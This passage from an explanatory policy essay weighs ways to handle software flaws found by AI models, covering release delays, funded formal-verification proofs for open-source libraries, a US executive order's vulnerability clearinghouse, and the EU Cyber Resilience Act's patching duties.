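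The benefit also depends on who stops working during the delay. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause in cryptography research, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that general lead carried over to cryptography and Chinese researchers kept working, such a pause would erase about two thirds of it. Project Glasswing was a better kind of delay because defenders could work while attackers waited.

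### Help for defenders

Helping defenders has an advantage over restriction because it does not require anyone to tell attackers and defenders apart. A proof that an open-source library is free of memory errors protects everyone who uses the proved version, and an attacker gains little from reading the proof.

Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 libraries shows that a donor can now supply such proofs on a large scale. But a changed library needs a new proof, which a volunteer can't write by hand. Useful support would therefore cover both the computing to repair proofs after every change and the people to write and review specifications, which models still do badly. The strongest objection is that the money might prevent more harm if it paid someone to sort the reports maintainers have already received, though nobody has compared the two uses.

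To help defenders, Trump's order asks agencies to create a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and prioritize repairs and patch distribution. Anthropic's reports are backlogged at these same steps, and the clearinghouse could save maintainers from receiving several reports of the same flaw. The order also asks agencies to make security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Private vetting is most likely to miss these organizations.

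Funding is less certain, because the order tells the budget office to find out whether existing grant programs have funds for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. It provides no new money and does not mention formal verification. Detection is also the stage where help is least needed, given the backlog of flaws that models have already found.

The clearinghouse would hold a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it. The order also puts the NSA, a code-breaking agency, among the agencies that set it up. Maintainers may therefore hesitate to report flaws to the clearinghouse, particularly if the NSA could keep some of them for its own use.

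Legal duties on software makers would place responsibility for security on the people best able to improve it. A maker can search its code for flaws before release, when no user is exposed, and can deliver updates automatically, which speeds up installation, the step that limits defenders most. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period and to report flaws that attackers are already using.

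Legal duties to patch software suit companies with paying customers. Mozilla had the staff to deal with AI-found flaws quickly, but a volunteer who maintains a small library might stop publishing it if the law required the same. European legislators largely exempted noncommercial open-source work for that reason, which leaves its upkeep to donors or to the companies that build products on it. A duty to supply patches also doesn't help the owners of equipment whose maker has closed. They have to isolate or replace it, and many of the utilities and hospitals that run such equipment can't afford to.
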